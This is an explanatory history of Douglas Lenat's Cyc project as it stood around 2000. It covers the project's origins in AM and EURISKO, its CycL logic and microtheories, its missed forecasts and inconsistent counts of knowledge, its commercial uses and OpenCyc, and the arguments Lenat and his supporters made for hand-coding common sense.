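# What the Cyc project's record said, around 2000, about building general intelligence by hand

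## What Cyc was and how it worked

Cyc (short for "encyclopedia", pronounced like "psych") is a computer system that stores everyday knowledge as logical statements. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium of American technology companies in Austin, Texas, and continued it from 1995 at his own company, Cycorp. He wanted people to write down, one statement at a time, what every adult takes for granted, and a program to reason from those statements. Lenat's examples in Stanford Magazine were that parents are older than their children and that people who go out in the rain get wet. He hoped that, with enough statements, the system could continue learning by itself and eventually become generally intelligent.

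By about 2000, the Cyc project had been running for some fifteen years and had accumulated about a million and a half statements, but it had not produced general intelligence. Few projects in artificial intelligence (AI) have pursued one idea for so long. Lenat regarded it as unfinished. Skeptics concluded that nobody can write common sense down by hand. Some people who still planned to build a general AI themselves blamed the way Cyc represented knowledge. Judging between these views requires knowing what Lenat's team built and why.

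### Two programs that ran dry

Lenat's work on machine discovery led him to common sense. His doctoral project at Stanford, finished in 1976, was a program called AM (Automated Mathematician). He gave it 115 elementary concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One was, roughly, to generalise any concept that has very few examples. AM kept an agenda of tasks, each with a numerical worth, carried out the task with the highest worth, and stored any resulting concept that scored as interesting. It went from sets to the natural numbers, then to the primes, and then to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Lenat supplied the familiar names himself, watching the runs and relabelling concepts when he recognised them.

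AM then stopped making discoveries. It fell back on trivial arithmetic and ended with a message that no task on its agenda had enough priority. Lenat explained this by counting how often heuristics contributed to discoveries. A typical discovery drew on about 24 heuristics, and a typical heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries. The total number of contributions was therefore about 24 times the number of heuristics and also about 24 times the number of discoveries, so the two numbers were roughly equal. Because AM could not make new heuristics, the number of discoveries it could make was more or less fixed from the start.

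Lenat wrote his next program, EURISKO, to remove that limit. It treated heuristics like any other concepts, so heuristics could change other heuristics. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, and won. He had weeded out bad heuristics by hand each morning, and he gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%. But EURISKO's heuristics for making heuristics ran out as well.

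Researchers disagreed even then about how much these programs showed. Ritchie and Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat had described AM too loosely for anyone to tell which part of it produced the results. In their reply, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown conceded some omissions and added an explanation of AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, and a small change to a short Lisp program often gives another meaningful mathematical function, while a small change to a heuristic in Lisp mostly gives nonsense. On this explanation, part of the trouble was how the heuristics were represented, whereas the lesson Lenat took into Cyc was that his programs had too little knowledge. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies, and both came up again in the dispute over Cyc.

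Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, the article that announced the project, argued that common sense would keep a discovery program going by supplying analogies. A doctor who has run out of medical ideas can think of the disease as an enemy in combat, and military knowledge will then suggest a move, such as containing the infection. If the system has a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within, and also has the correspondence between medicine and warfare, it can propose that a medical version of the rule ought to exist and fill in most of the substitutions itself. On this account, people do not run out of ideas because they have an immense stock of unrelated knowledge to borrow from.

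### Brittle expert systems

The failures of commercial expert systems gave Lenat a further reason. These programs imitated a specialist's judgement in a narrow field by applying many if-then rules. They did well within their field but failed on cases slightly outside those their makers had foreseen, a weakness that AI researchers call brittleness. The journalist Clive Thompson gave an example in *The Know-It-All Machine*, a 2001 article for the magazine Lingua Franca that is excerpted at length in Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*. A car-loan program had approved an eighteen-year-old who claimed twenty years of work experience, because nobody had written a rule to compare the two numbers.

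Lenat and colleagues illustrated the problem with one medical rule: if a doctor asks a patient "do you have x?" and the patient answers yes, conclude that the patient has x. A human reader finds this sensible but also sees when to distrust it, for example when x is something people lie about. The program can't make that judgment, because it treats the interview only as a function that returns yes, no or unknown. For the program, the rule might as well read "if F083(A,B,C) gives D, conclude F002(B,C)", since the reader supplies its meaning. Programmers can add an exception after each wrong diagnosis, but they have to list the things patients lie about one by one, and the list changes with social mores.

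### Priming the pump

Lenat rejected the obvious alternative of letting a computer pick up common sense by reading, because he thought reading already requires it. In *CYC* (1995), he compared a sentence in which the police arrest the demonstrators because "they" feared violence with one in which "they" advocated it. The grammar is identical, so only someone who knows a little about police and demonstrators can tell that "they" means the police in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second. Learning in general seemed circular to him in the same way, since a learner builds on what it already knows. He liked to cite HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which wishes its teacher good morning when it is switched on and says it is ready for its first lesson. He pointed out to Thompson, in the passage that Afflictor reprints, that a machine that can say this must already know what a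 morning is and how to address a doctor.

The plan therefore had three steps. People would first enter basic knowledge by hand. Once the system had enough of it, it would learn by reading. After it had taken in what people had written, it would learn by experiment and discover things nobody had written down. This last step revived the aim of AM and EURISKO, now with broad knowledge of the world to draw on. Lenat compared the move from the first step to the second to a pump. An old hand pump draws water only after someone has poured some in, and the hand-written statements would prime the "knowledge pump" in the same way. In 1995 he estimated that this would take about a million statements.

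A simple growth equation can describe Cyc's plan. Let K be the amount of knowledge in the system, h the amount people enter in a year, and r the amount the system adds in a year for each unit it already holds. Then K grows by h + rK a year. While rK is small, growth is nearly linear and comes almost entirely from the staff. Once K is larger than h/r, the system adds more than the staff do, and its contribution increases as K grows. Lenat's own view was less simple, since he expected r to stay close to zero until the system reached a critical mass. The equation still shows that a large K proves little by itself, because the plan needed r to rise while K was still small enough for people to enter by hand.

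Lenat's team started from articles in a one-volume desk encyclopedia, mainly to capture the knowledge the articles left out. A person took an article, encoded its stated facts, moved each fact up to the most general concept for which it held, and then wrote down whatever the author had assumed the reader to know. Lenat later described this work as automating the white space in documents. The first article was about coke, the fuel. To understand its three sentences, a reader must know that half a piece of coke is still coke, that a fuel stores energy for release at another time or place, and that people run an industrial process only if what comes out is worth more than what went in. Lenat and colleagues also worked through a pair of sentences that the AI pioneer John McCarthy had suggested, in which Napoleon dies on St. Helena and Wellington is saddened. Readers assume without noticing that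 Wellington was still alive, that the deaths of famous people become news, and that news of this one would reach an old enemy.

Cyc was built by hand-coding, which means that people entered its knowledge instead of the system learning it. Each fact or rule in Cyc's knowledge base is called an assertion. Cyc's ontology consists of the concepts that the assertions are about and the relations among those concepts.

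### From frames to logic

In 1985 Cyc stored its knowledge in frames. A frame is like a form for one concept, with labelled blanks called slots; the frame for coke had a colour slot with the entry "gray". Specific frames inherit from general ones, so the frame for irrigation needed little more than a note about pipes, ditches and pumps. The frame for transporting supplied the rest.

The doctor's rule shows what inheritance could do. The person who enters the rule records that asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which in turn falls under communicating and involves remembering. The conditions in the frame for communicating include that the listener can understand the message and that the speaker wants to convey it. The frame for remembering requires that the memory be accurate. Nobody has filled in the slot for the ways an interview question can fail, but the program can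 compute an entry from the slot's definition by gathering the conditions of every step involved and negating them. In the worked example of Lenat and colleagues, this yields six exceptions to the rule, such as that the patient did not understand the question, did not want to give the true answer, or misremembered. No medical expert supplied these exceptions. They follow from general assertions about talking and remembering, which would also serve a rule about witnesses in court.

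Frames suit statements that give one thing one property, but much of common sense has a different form. Lenat listed cases that his team had found awkward. "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio" relates three things and belongs in no single frame. A belief about somebody else's wish puts one statement inside another. "Every married person married someone" needs the logical words "every" and "some". The team also wanted assertions about assertions, for example that one rule has more exceptions than another. They therefore moved Cyc to a richer language, CycL, around 1990. Its core is first-order predicate calculus, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not", with extensions for making statements about relations and assertions.

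In Cyc's early design, each assertion carried a number for its certainty, and dozens of people were inventing these numbers. Any two numbers can be ranked, so a made-up difference in the fourth decimal place could decide which of two unrelated rules took precedence. Lenat's team dropped the numbers except where real statistics existed. After that, Cyc treated each assertion as true by default, and it gathered arguments for and against a conclusion and compared them.

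The project also gave up its single common pool of assertions. At first every assertion had to be true in all circumstances, but hardly any common sense is. People can usually see one another's noses and not one another's hearts, but in total darkness they see neither, and a heart surgeon sees both. The project therefore grouped assertions into microtheories. Assertions within a microtheory must be consistent with one another but may contradict those in other microtheories, so one microtheory can describe an ordinary day and another a world with vampires. Lenat compared microtheories to the plates in a suit of armour, each small and rigid, with joints between them. They also spared him from having to settle old philosophical questions, such as which theory of time is correct, because Cyc could use several theories that together covered the common cases.

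### A bronze statue in CycL

A short example shows how these parts work together. It is an illustration and not the record of a session with Cyc. The words `isa`, `genls` and `implies` belong to CycL, and the other names are simplified. Suppose a microtheory about artworks contains two assertions:

```
(genls BronzeStatue Statue)
(implies (isa ?X BronzeStatue)
         (madeOf ?X Bronze))
```

The first means that every bronze statue is a statue. The second is a rule: for any thing `?X`, if it is a bronze statue, then its material is bronze. A separate microtheory describes one particular foundry. It inherits everything in the artworks microtheory and adds a fact about a statue with the name Rider:

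```
(isa Rider BronzeStatue)
```

Someone now asks, within the foundry microtheory, whether Rider is a statue, written in CycL as `(isa Rider Statue)`. The inference engine, the program that derives answers from the assertions, first searches for exactly that statement in the foundry microtheory and the one it inherits from. When it finds no match, it works backwards, searching for anything from which the statement would follow. The `genls` assertion fits because every bronze statue is a statue, so the engine now asks whether Rider is a bronze statue. That statement is in the foundry microtheory, so the engine answers yes, with the two assertions together as the justification. It answers the query `(madeOf Rider ?WHAT)` in the same way, using the rule, and returns `Bronze`. In a microtheory with no link to the foundry, neither query would find anything about Rider.

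Now the foundry melts Rider down for scrap, and someone enters `(meltedDown Rider)`. Both queries give the same answers as before. The answer that Rider is made of bronze is still correct, but the answer that Rider is a statue is wrong, because Rider is now molten bronze. Every step of the engine's reasoning was valid, and no assertion contradicted the conclusion. The knowledge base lacks the assumption that a statue is a statue because of its shape and that melting destroys the shape. People leave this unsaid because everybody knows it, and a person writing down facts about statues is likely to leave it out for the same reason.

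The narrowest repair is one more rule:

```
(implies (meltedDown ?X)
         (not (isa ?X Statue)))
```

The engine now has an argument for each side, and the staff must also make sure that the new one overrides the old. This fixes the problem for statues but not for bells, coins or keys. A better repair is a general rule that melting destroys any object whose kind depends on its shape but leaves its material what it was. Lenat used the same distinction in one of his own examples of common sense. Each half of a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but neither half of a table is a table. Hand-coding was only ever conceivable because a single assertion this general covers thousands of cases. Yet the general rule has exceptions too, since a candle that has melted a little is still a candle. The only way to learn whether such gaps become rarer as a knowledge base grows, or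 just more obscure, is to build one.

The search is trivial with a handful of assertions, but not with a million. If ten rules fit at every backward step and the answer is six steps away, the engine may have to try a million (10<sup>6</sup>) lines of reasoning. Frames had kept this number down because the program mostly followed a fixed path from slot to slot. A richer logic can state more, so it gives the engine more to try. The search is also limited in principle, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it follows from given premises. When a search has found nothing, there is therefore no general way to tell whether it will eventually succeed or never end.

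Lenat's team gave up completeness, the guarantee that the engine will find every answer that follows from the assertions, for the sake of expressiveness and speed. They also wrote special procedures for frequent patterns of inference, such as climbing a chain of `genls` links. Giving up completeness made Cyc harder to judge by its answers. When it failed to answer, the necessary assertion might have been missing, or the search might have stopped too early, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. More hand-coding would fix the first problem but could make the second worse.

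### What people built by hand

In the foundry example, the symbol `Statue` connects only to other symbols. If someone consistently replaced every name in the knowledge base with a code such as F083, the engine would return the same answers in code. Lenat and colleagues had used this same test against expert systems. Their remedy was to connect each term to many others, up to a general model of the world. They expressly excluded perceptual knowledge, such as visual scenes, from what they set out to represent. Grounding is the general term for whatever connects a system's symbols to the things they stand for. A camera and a program that recognises statues would provide some grounding, and perhaps the people who type in and read the symbols do too. A system that had watched metal melt might not need anyone to write the missing rule. Readers of Cyc's record disagree, among other things, about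 whether a dense enough web of symbols can do without such contact with the world.

Cyc was an attempt to build what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system competent across the range of tasks that people can do, though the label spread only after 2000. Building it "by hand" could refer to designing its architecture, which consisted of CycL, the microtheories and the inference engine, or to writing the knowledge that went into it. Cyc's makers did both, but only writing the knowledge is hand-coding. Every AI system has an architecture that somebody designed, including a neural network that learns from examples. People could design a general intelligence without writing its knowledge themselves, so evidence that they cannot type in common sense fast enough does not show that they cannot design a system that acquires it.

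The difference matters most for a seed AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term around 2000 for a designed initial system meant to become generally intelligent by improving itself. Its makers would carefully design the architecture and expect the system to acquire most of its knowledge later, through its own work. Lenat's program EURISKO was closer to this description than Cyc, since it started small and could rewrite its own heuristics. Lenat built Cyc in response to what he thought had made EURISKO stop progressing.

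## What Cyc had promised and delivered by 2000

Lenat and colleagues' 1985 article on their plan for Cyc included a timetable and eight goals, with what they would do if they missed each one. They expected the work to take about ten years. A small group of researchers would first encode some 400 encyclopedia articles, about a thousand paragraphs in all, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Two articles counted as the same type if somebody could easily make the second by copying and editing the first, so an article on lions would also serve for tigers, but not for cheese. At the end of this phase Cyc would have about 10,000 frames. Between 1988 and 1993, ten to fifty lightly trained people would add the other 99% of the encyclopedia, about 30,000 articles, by copying and editing. The team estimated that this would take about 150 person-years if each person added a paragraph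 a day.

The amount of work left depended on how quickly the need for new common-sense frames fell. In the autumn of 1985 an average article required dozens of them. The team guessed that after the first few thousand articles the rate would settle at one new frame for every ten articles. The remaining 27,000 or so articles would then require about 2,700 more frames, compared with about 650,000 at two dozen per article. If the rate did not fall, the team wrote, that would be an interesting finding about common sense, and Cyc might need a different organisation, perhaps one connected to simulations of the world.

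Some of the conditions were strict. The team would rethink the entire project if the first 400 types of article were not within reach after a few years. The goal of making other programs work better by connecting them to Cyc was easier to defend. If those programs did not improve, the team could say that Cyc had not yet passed the "knee of the curve", and could keep saying so until Cyc reached its final size.

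In 1985, Lenat and colleagues suggested learning by reading as a possible way to finish the encyclopedia, but gave no date for it. In their 1990 mid-term report, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha expected Cyc to learn by reading from about 1995. In his 1995 progress article, Lenat recalled the date more loosely as the mid-1990s and made it depend on the million hand-written assertions, which he called axioms, that were meant to get this learning started.

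| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 400 articles of distinct types encoded before a larger staff starts in 1988 | Lenat's 1995 figures are for concepts and axioms, not articles |
| 1985 | About 30,000 more articles between 1988 and 1993, by copying and editing | No completion reported in 1995; the team was by then encoding everyday situations instead |
| 1985 | If the project succeeds, products such as "knowledge utilities" in the mid to late 1990s | Specialised contracts and one use in web search, but no general utility |
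| 1990 | Learning by reading from about 1995 | Staff still entering assertions by hand in 2001 |
| 1995 | A word processor that checks content, for example for promises the author has not kept, in about ten years | Not yet due in 2000; still on a list of possible uses in 2002 |
| March 2001 | OpenCyc 1.0, a free version of part of Cyc, on 1 July 2001 | Version 0.6 in April 2002, version 1.0 in 2006 |
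| 2001 | 10 million assertions in 2002 | About 1.5 million in spring 2002 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 24.5 million as late as 2017 |

By 1995, Lenat's account of Cyc no longer mentioned the encyclopedia. He described a team working through situations such as a wedding, a camping trip, a business meeting and a visit to the supermarket, each with its own microtheory. He did not report how many encyclopedia articles the team had finished or how much new common sense each one required, although the amount required per article would have been the best test of the 1985 plan. It is therefore unclear whether the team met its early targets late or abandoned them for a method it preferred.

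The forecast about reading is easier to judge. Lenat wrote in 1995 that Cyc had roughly the million axioms it needed, but he described the project as still "moving toward the transition point" where learning would take over. He gave the target and the count in the same article, so he may have set the target partly in hindsight. Cyc passed a million axioms, and people went on typing in assertions. *Birth of a Thinking Machine* (Hiltzik, 2001), a Los Angeles Times article, described the working day of Charles Klein, a metaphysician who had answered an advertisement for "ontological engineers" in Jobs for Philosophers. Klein typed assertions into Cyc and answered the program's requests for clarification. Those requests could show where an entry was unclear, but Klein supplied the knowledge.

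The 2001 forecasts could not have been based on this way of working. Going from 1.4 million to 10 million assertions in a year would have required each of Cycorp's 65 employees to enter more than 500 every working day. Growth that fast needed either many outside contributors or a system that acquired most of its knowledge itself.

### What the totals counted

The published totals look like a series, but they come from different people and measure different things.

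| Date | Concepts | Assertions | Effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, before a clean-up | not given | about 2 million (implied) | not given | not given |
| 1994, after the clean-up | not given | about 500,000 | not given | not given |
| November 1995 | about 100,000 | about 1 million written by hand | about 100 person-years | not given |
| June 2001 | not given | more than 1.4 million | about 500 person-years | about $50 million |
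| Spring 2002 | not given | about 1.5 million | 600 person-years | $60 million |

The two figures for 1994 come from Finney (2001), a programmer who was replying on a mailing list to Hiltzik's article. He drew on a report by Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who had visited the project in 1994. According to Finney, Lenat's team had cut the database to a quarter of its size shortly before the visit by removing redundant entries, leaving about half a million. This account is second-hand, but if the figures are right, Cyc held more entries just before the clean-up than it did in 2002, though that would not mean it knew more. They would also mean that the number of entries tripled between the 1994 clean-up and 2002, whereas it grew by only about half if measured from Lenat's round figure of a million in 1995. Lenat may have been counting all the axioms his staff had ever written, including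 those they later removed.

Lenat called the exact number of assertions a red herring and gave occupations as an example. Cyc knew about a thousand of them. Its staff had entered one assertion that two occupations are separate unless one is a kind of the other, plus about a thousand more, such as that surgeons are doctors. They could instead have written out every pair, such as that surgeons are rarely masons and doctors are rarely plumbers. That would have added about a million assertions without adding any knowledge. Counting concepts has the same weakness. Cyc could form the expression `LiquidForm(nitrogen)` from two terms it already had, so liquid nitrogen did not need to count as a separate concept.

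The rewrite around 1990 makes comparison with the first years even harder because it changed the natural unit to count. In 1985 that unit was the frame. The early frame for coke contained seven statements about coke, including its colour, its hardness and the process that produces it, and two more recording who created the frame and when. In a logical language, that frame becomes seven assertions, or nine if the record-keeping counts. The new language could also reduce totals, since one rule with the word "every" can replace entries in hundreds of frames. The 10,000 frames expected in 1985 and the million axioms of 1995 therefore cannot be plotted on the same curve.

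Lenat added in 1995 that Cyc had inferred and stored millions of further statements. He left these out of his count of one million, which was sensible because a program can derive any number of trivial conclusions. Hiltzik told newspaper readers that the 1.4 million assertions of 2001 were a mixture of root words, names, descriptions, abstract concepts and a method of inference, which left them unable to tell what counted as one assertion.

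The figures for labour are rough as well. A person-century over eleven years is about nine people at a time, yet Lenat wrote in the same article of dozens of people entering knowledge, and Hiltzik reported teams that occasionally exceeded a hundred. Lenat may have counted only part of the staff. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gave 600 person-years and $60 million, less than a year after Hiltzik gave 500 and $50 million. A staff of 65 would have added only about fifty person-years in those nine months, not a hundred, so at least one of the two totals was a loose estimate.

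A shortage of labour could explain part of the early delay, but it is a less likely explanation for the later delay. By Lenat's count, the project had by 1995 used only two-thirds of the labour that the 1985 plan set aside for copying and editing alone. By 2001 it had used more than three times the planned amount. Person-years had risen about fivefold since 1995, while the number of reported assertions had risen by less than half, though the units are too uncertain to give a reliable figure for labour per assertion.

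### From consortium to company

MCC's member companies, including Motorola, Kodak and Hewlett-Packard, had founded the consortium in 1982 because they feared that Japanese firms would take over the computer market. They had money for long projects and did not need Cyc to earn anything for years. This arrangement ended just as the original ten-year plan ran out. Stanford Magazine dates Cycorp, the separate company that took over the work, to 1994, while Hiltzik dates it to 1995. According to the biographical note in Lenat's lecture slides, *Why “AI” is Only Half the Answer* (2018), he founded Cycorp at the very end of 1994 and it carried on the work from January 1995, which explains the different dates.

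Cycorp supported itself through contracts with government agencies and private firms for specialised uses of Cyc, so some of the person-years after 1995 must have gone into work for customers. Neither press account separates that work from the writing of common-sense knowledge. About twenty of the 65 employees in 2001 were philosophers, and smaller groups specialised in subjects from theology to physics, so Cycorp had not become an ordinary software company.

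Cyc became harder for outsiders to assess. Cycorp published little about the system's progress after the 1995 article, and Hiltzik wrote that only specialists and a handful of licensed firms and agencies had seen or used Cyc. Outsiders mostly had to rely on what Lenat told reporters. Exceptions included Pratt's report on his visit and the Pentagon's 1998 comparison of AI systems. In 2001, however, Finney found no sign that Lenat's team had invited another outsider to examine Cyc since Pratt.

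### What customers used it for

Cyc did have customers. Lycos, a web search engine, used it until 2001 to distinguish between the meanings of search terms. Cover Pages, a website about markup languages, gives an example of the problem. A search engine that offers follow-up questions by filling in a template may respond to a search for "Bolivia" by suggesting "Where can I get free Bolivia online?" Cyc had the knowledge to leave that suggestion out. Doing so takes only a few facts about what kind of thing Bolivia is, and a wrong answer does little harm, so the task suited a knowledge base with many gaps.

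Cycorp also worked for drug companies on their vocabularies and data. Details are scarce, but Hiltzik named GlaxoSmithKline among the project's funders, and Stanford Magazine listed it as a client. Such funding would show that Cyc was already useful only if it paid for a program the company's staff relied on, rather than for research the company hoped to use one day.

Defence was the other main source of work. According to Hiltzik, the Pentagon compared Cyc with a dozen other AI systems in July 1998. Each team was given 300 pages of difficult material to enter into its system, then a series of complicated strategic questions. Cycorp said that Cyc scored better than all the others put together, and the Pentagon made it the core of a new programme to develop large knowledge bases. Finney accepted the result but argued that it showed less than it seemed to, because Cyc and its trainers had practised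 entering material and answering questions about it for years, and the contest did not test everyday knowledge that nobody had entered for the occasion. His point seems right, though he knew the contest only from the newspaper. The result is still evidence that Cyc's language and inference engine were good tools for experts.

A demonstration for another defence project shows both the skill and its limits. When an engineer told Cyc that they would be discussing anthrax, the program asked whether this meant the heavy-metal band, the bacterium or the disease. The engineer then asked how toxic the bacterium was to people, and Cyc ruled out the possibility that "people" meant People magazine. A system needs broad knowledge to recognise that a magazine cannot be poisoned, but a user who has just mentioned a bacterium may see no need to consider the magazine at all.

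Lenat warned in 1995 that most of the applications on his list were not yet under way. Those with working prototypes included a program that found mistakes in personnel records, such as employees hired before they were born. An earlier article had described another program that retrieved photographs by the meaning of their captions. Hiltzik's 2001 article gave similar examples. In it, Lenat explained how Cyc could correct birth dates in payroll files, and a search for people relaxing found pictures of men with surfboards. Reporters may simply have liked these examples, so the repetition does not prove that nothing else had been built. In 2001 Cycorp was still preparing two stand-alone products, one to find security holes in computer networks and one to answer questions in ordinary English. Its chief executive, Dwight Lodge, wanted the company to become "the Intel of intelligent software",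 with Cyc inside other firms' programs.

### OpenCyc

OpenCyc was to give the public its first direct look at Cyc. Some accounts date it to 2001 and others to 2002. Lenat announced it in a conference speech on 6 March 2001, and Cover Pages carried Cycorp's statement that version 1.0 would come out on 1 July. On 29 May a notice, quoted on the mailing list where Finney wrote, moved the release to late summer "to ensure a high-quality release". Stanford Magazine's spring 2002 issue still described the release as due that year.

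OpenCyc 0.6 was released in April 2002. De hÓra (2002) reported the release to another mailing list on 6 April, and the release history kept by OSDN, a software download site, gives the same date. This first version had 9,000 terms and 100,000 facts, more than the 6,000 concepts and 60,000 assertions that Cycorp had promised, but still a small part of Cyc. Users could browse it, add facts and ask questions in CycL. Cycorp supplied the inference engine only in compiled form, so users could run it but not read how it worked. Version 1.0 followed in 2006. According to OSnews' *OpenCyc 1.0 Released*, it covered the complete Cyc ontology, with over 260,000 terms and 1.8 million assertions defining them.

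Cycorp hoped the release would also change how Cyc acquired knowledge. Users would be able to propose new facts for a technical board to review, and Stanford Magazine reported that Cyc would "start learning from conversations" with people outside the company. In the spring of 2002, learning from the public had not yet begun, and the conversations would still depend on people telling Cyc things one at a time.

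Around 2000, neither Lenat nor his critics disputed that Cyc was large, that customers were paying for it, that it was years behind Lenat's own schedule, or that it did not yet learn by itself. Nils Nilsson, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, knew of nobody else who was trying to master all of common sense.

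## Lenat's view that the project was unfinished, not refuted

Lenat did not think slow progress counted against Cyc. He expected a knowledge base to be of little general use until it was very large, and to improve quickly after that. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had pioneered expert systems, had made this argument well before the project fell behind. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) set out three hypotheses and a research programme based on them.

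### Why an unfinished Cyc would look unimpressive

The first hypothesis, the knowledge principle, is that a program does a complex task well mainly because it has a great deal of specific knowledge about it. The main evidence was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others had written to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For a compound of 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom, the number of structures it had to consider fell as its makers added knowledge:

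| Knowledge in the program | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Plus the number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
| Plus rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Plus first principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Plus rules for reading magnetic resonance data | 1 |

Three additions of knowledge to Dendral cut the number of candidates by a factor of 40, and a fourth cut it by a factor of a million. Anyone who tested the program just before that last step would have seen over a million candidates left, and might have concluded that knowledge helps only a little. These figures don't quite show that knowledge suddenly becomes much more useful once there is enough of it, because the resonance rules might have produced most of the reduction without the earlier additions. In that case, the kind of knowledge mattered more than the amount.

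Lenat and Feigenbaum thought most hard tasks followed a similar curve. With too little knowledge, a program cannot state the problem. Above that minimum, each new piece of knowledge is worth more than the one before, until the program is as good as an ordinary practitioner. Further knowledge covers rarer and rarer cases. In a narrow field, 50 to 1,000 rules are often enough to reach the practitioner's level. They estimated that all the knowledge for everyday life amounts to about a million concepts, and guessed that a system would need between 20% and 50% of them.

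The second hypothesis, the breadth hypothesis, explains why so many are necessary. In an unfamiliar situation, an intelligent system often has to fall back on more general knowledge or draw an analogy with a distant subject. An engineer with a faulty circuit of an unknown type can try general electronics, then look for a break as one would in a water pipe, then switch the device off and on, and finally smack it. None of this knowledge is about the circuit, and nobody could have listed in advance which parts of it would help. Reading requires similarly broad knowledge. Two sentences of the lead story in the Wall Street Journal of 7 April 1987 contained the metaphors of a legal "battle", a protection that a court "dismantled" and a "crippling" bond.

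Lenat and Feigenbaum also claimed that no new method of reasoning was needed. They thought that AI researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, and that a strategy for choosing among these methods was itself knowledge that a standard program could apply. They called this the "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis".

If all this is right, a system with only a small part of common sense will fail on ordinary questions and learn almost nothing by itself, even if its design is sound, because nothing else makes up for the missing knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum's graph of learning speed against knowledge placed every program written by then at the far left, where the curve was nearly flat. But if the claim about reasoning methods is wrong and some unknown method is missing, the curve stays flat however much knowledge people add. In the early years, nobody can tell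 that case from the one Lenat expected.

### The mattress in the road

Lenat argued that almost nobody else was attempting something like Cyc because AI research kept stopping at local optima, approaches that no small change would improve even though a very different approach might work better. The first was the program with clever general methods and hardly any knowledge, which is easy to write and succeeds on small problems. Expert systems were an improvement, but their makers had stopped there too. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared common sense to a mattress lying in the road, which nobody stops to drag away because each driver can steer round it in a moment. Similarly, a researcher who can build a program for a narrow version of a task in six months has little reason to spend ten years on the general problem first, and a student with two years for a thesis has even less.

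Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that connecting many existing expert systems, which might have taken less work, would fail because each system leaves out whatever its makers could do without. Their example was a program that schedules machines in a factory. If someone drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine, a person can see that the machine can still take large parts, but that small ones might fall through. The scheduling program has no description of the plate at that level of detail. Connecting it to another expert system would help only if both shared an account of solid objects, holes and falling. Across hundreds of systems, this shared account would come close to covering all of common sense.

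Lenat was still making this case in 2002, when he told Stanford Magazine that his critics suffered from physics envy and were looking for an equation of thought short enough to print on a T-shirt. He and Feigenbaum had made the same charge in 1987, in a list of vain hopes that included "If only our neural net were big enough."

This argument convincingly explains why Cyc had so few rivals, but it gives much less reason to expect that Cyc would succeed. An approach can require a large early investment and still never outperform the alternatives. One could make the same argument for the early years of any long project, including a hopeless one.

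### What his supporters endorsed

The best-known supporter was Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Lenat and Feigenbaum said that many of their ideas came from conversations with him and others, and they cited his remark that the more you know, the faster you can learn. He also supplied one of their three estimates of how much a person knows, which was about 800,000 long-term memories by the age of 21, based on storing four an hour for roughly 200,000 hours. In 2003 the journalist Mark Baard reported that Minsky had called AI research "brain-dead" and had held up Cyc as the exception. Minsky thus endorsed the goal, the need for a very large stock of common sense, and a rough idea of its size, but these statements did not commit him to CycL or to Lenat's dates.

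Mark Stefik, another AI researcher, told Lenat and Feigenbaum that much work in the field had stalled and would be held back until there was enough recorded knowledge to experiment on. This supports building the knowledge base as a research tool, which could be useful even if it never learned anything by itself. The economist Robin Hanson later defended Cyc too.

The agreement on a million is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of the three estimates depends on a guessed multiplier. Minsky's method gives eight million if the guess is forty memories an hour. The second estimate came from a Japanese dictionary project with 200,000 words in each of a few languages, and the third came from Cyc, based on 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each.

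Cyc's own estimate of thirty frames per article, for all 30,000 articles, is also hard to reconcile with the 1985 plan. That plan relied on the need for new frames falling to one for every ten articles, while thirty per article is about the rate for the first ones. The two figures may count different things, since the later one could include frames for each article's subject as well as for the common sense behind it. If they are comparable, the team had given up its most useful forecast within two years.

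### How Lenat explained the delay

Lenat and Feigenbaum expected a knowledge base of under a million frames to bring a significant gain in performance, and estimated that building it would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and ten years. The estimated size then changed repeatedly. In 1991 the journalist Paul Wallich reported that Lenat expected reading to become an easier way to add knowledge than hand-coding once Cyc had about ten million facts, in 1994 or 1995. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), the interviewer asked Lenat why his target had gone from one million rules to two million and then to four. "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are," he replied. He said Cyc would need 20 to 40 million more items over the next decade, from textbooks, newspapers, literature and other sources. Lenat's 1995 article again put the critical mass at a million.

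These numbers are not all in the same unit, and some of the change may have an innocent explanation. The 20 to 40 million items look more like an estimate of how much there was to know than of how much Cyc needed before it could read. But Lenat told WIRED that people would have to enter them over ten years, and he did not say that Cyc would collect them by reading.

Lenat's explanation, that human language is more ambiguous than he had thought, is plausible, but it also counts somewhat against the plan. If each sentence needs more background knowledge than expected, people have to type in more before Cyc can start reading.

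By 2001 Lenat's forecast had come to depend on the volunteers he expected through OpenCyc. He drew a graph for Clive Thompson on which Cyc's knowledge rose slowly from 1985 to 2000 and then, with the volunteers' help, turned sharply upward. It would level off only when Cyc had read everything there was to read and had to do experiments to learn more. The volunteers would have increased the amount people entered, but not the rate at which Cyc added to its own knowledge. So even if they had come, the steeper curve would not have shown that the knowledge pump was working.

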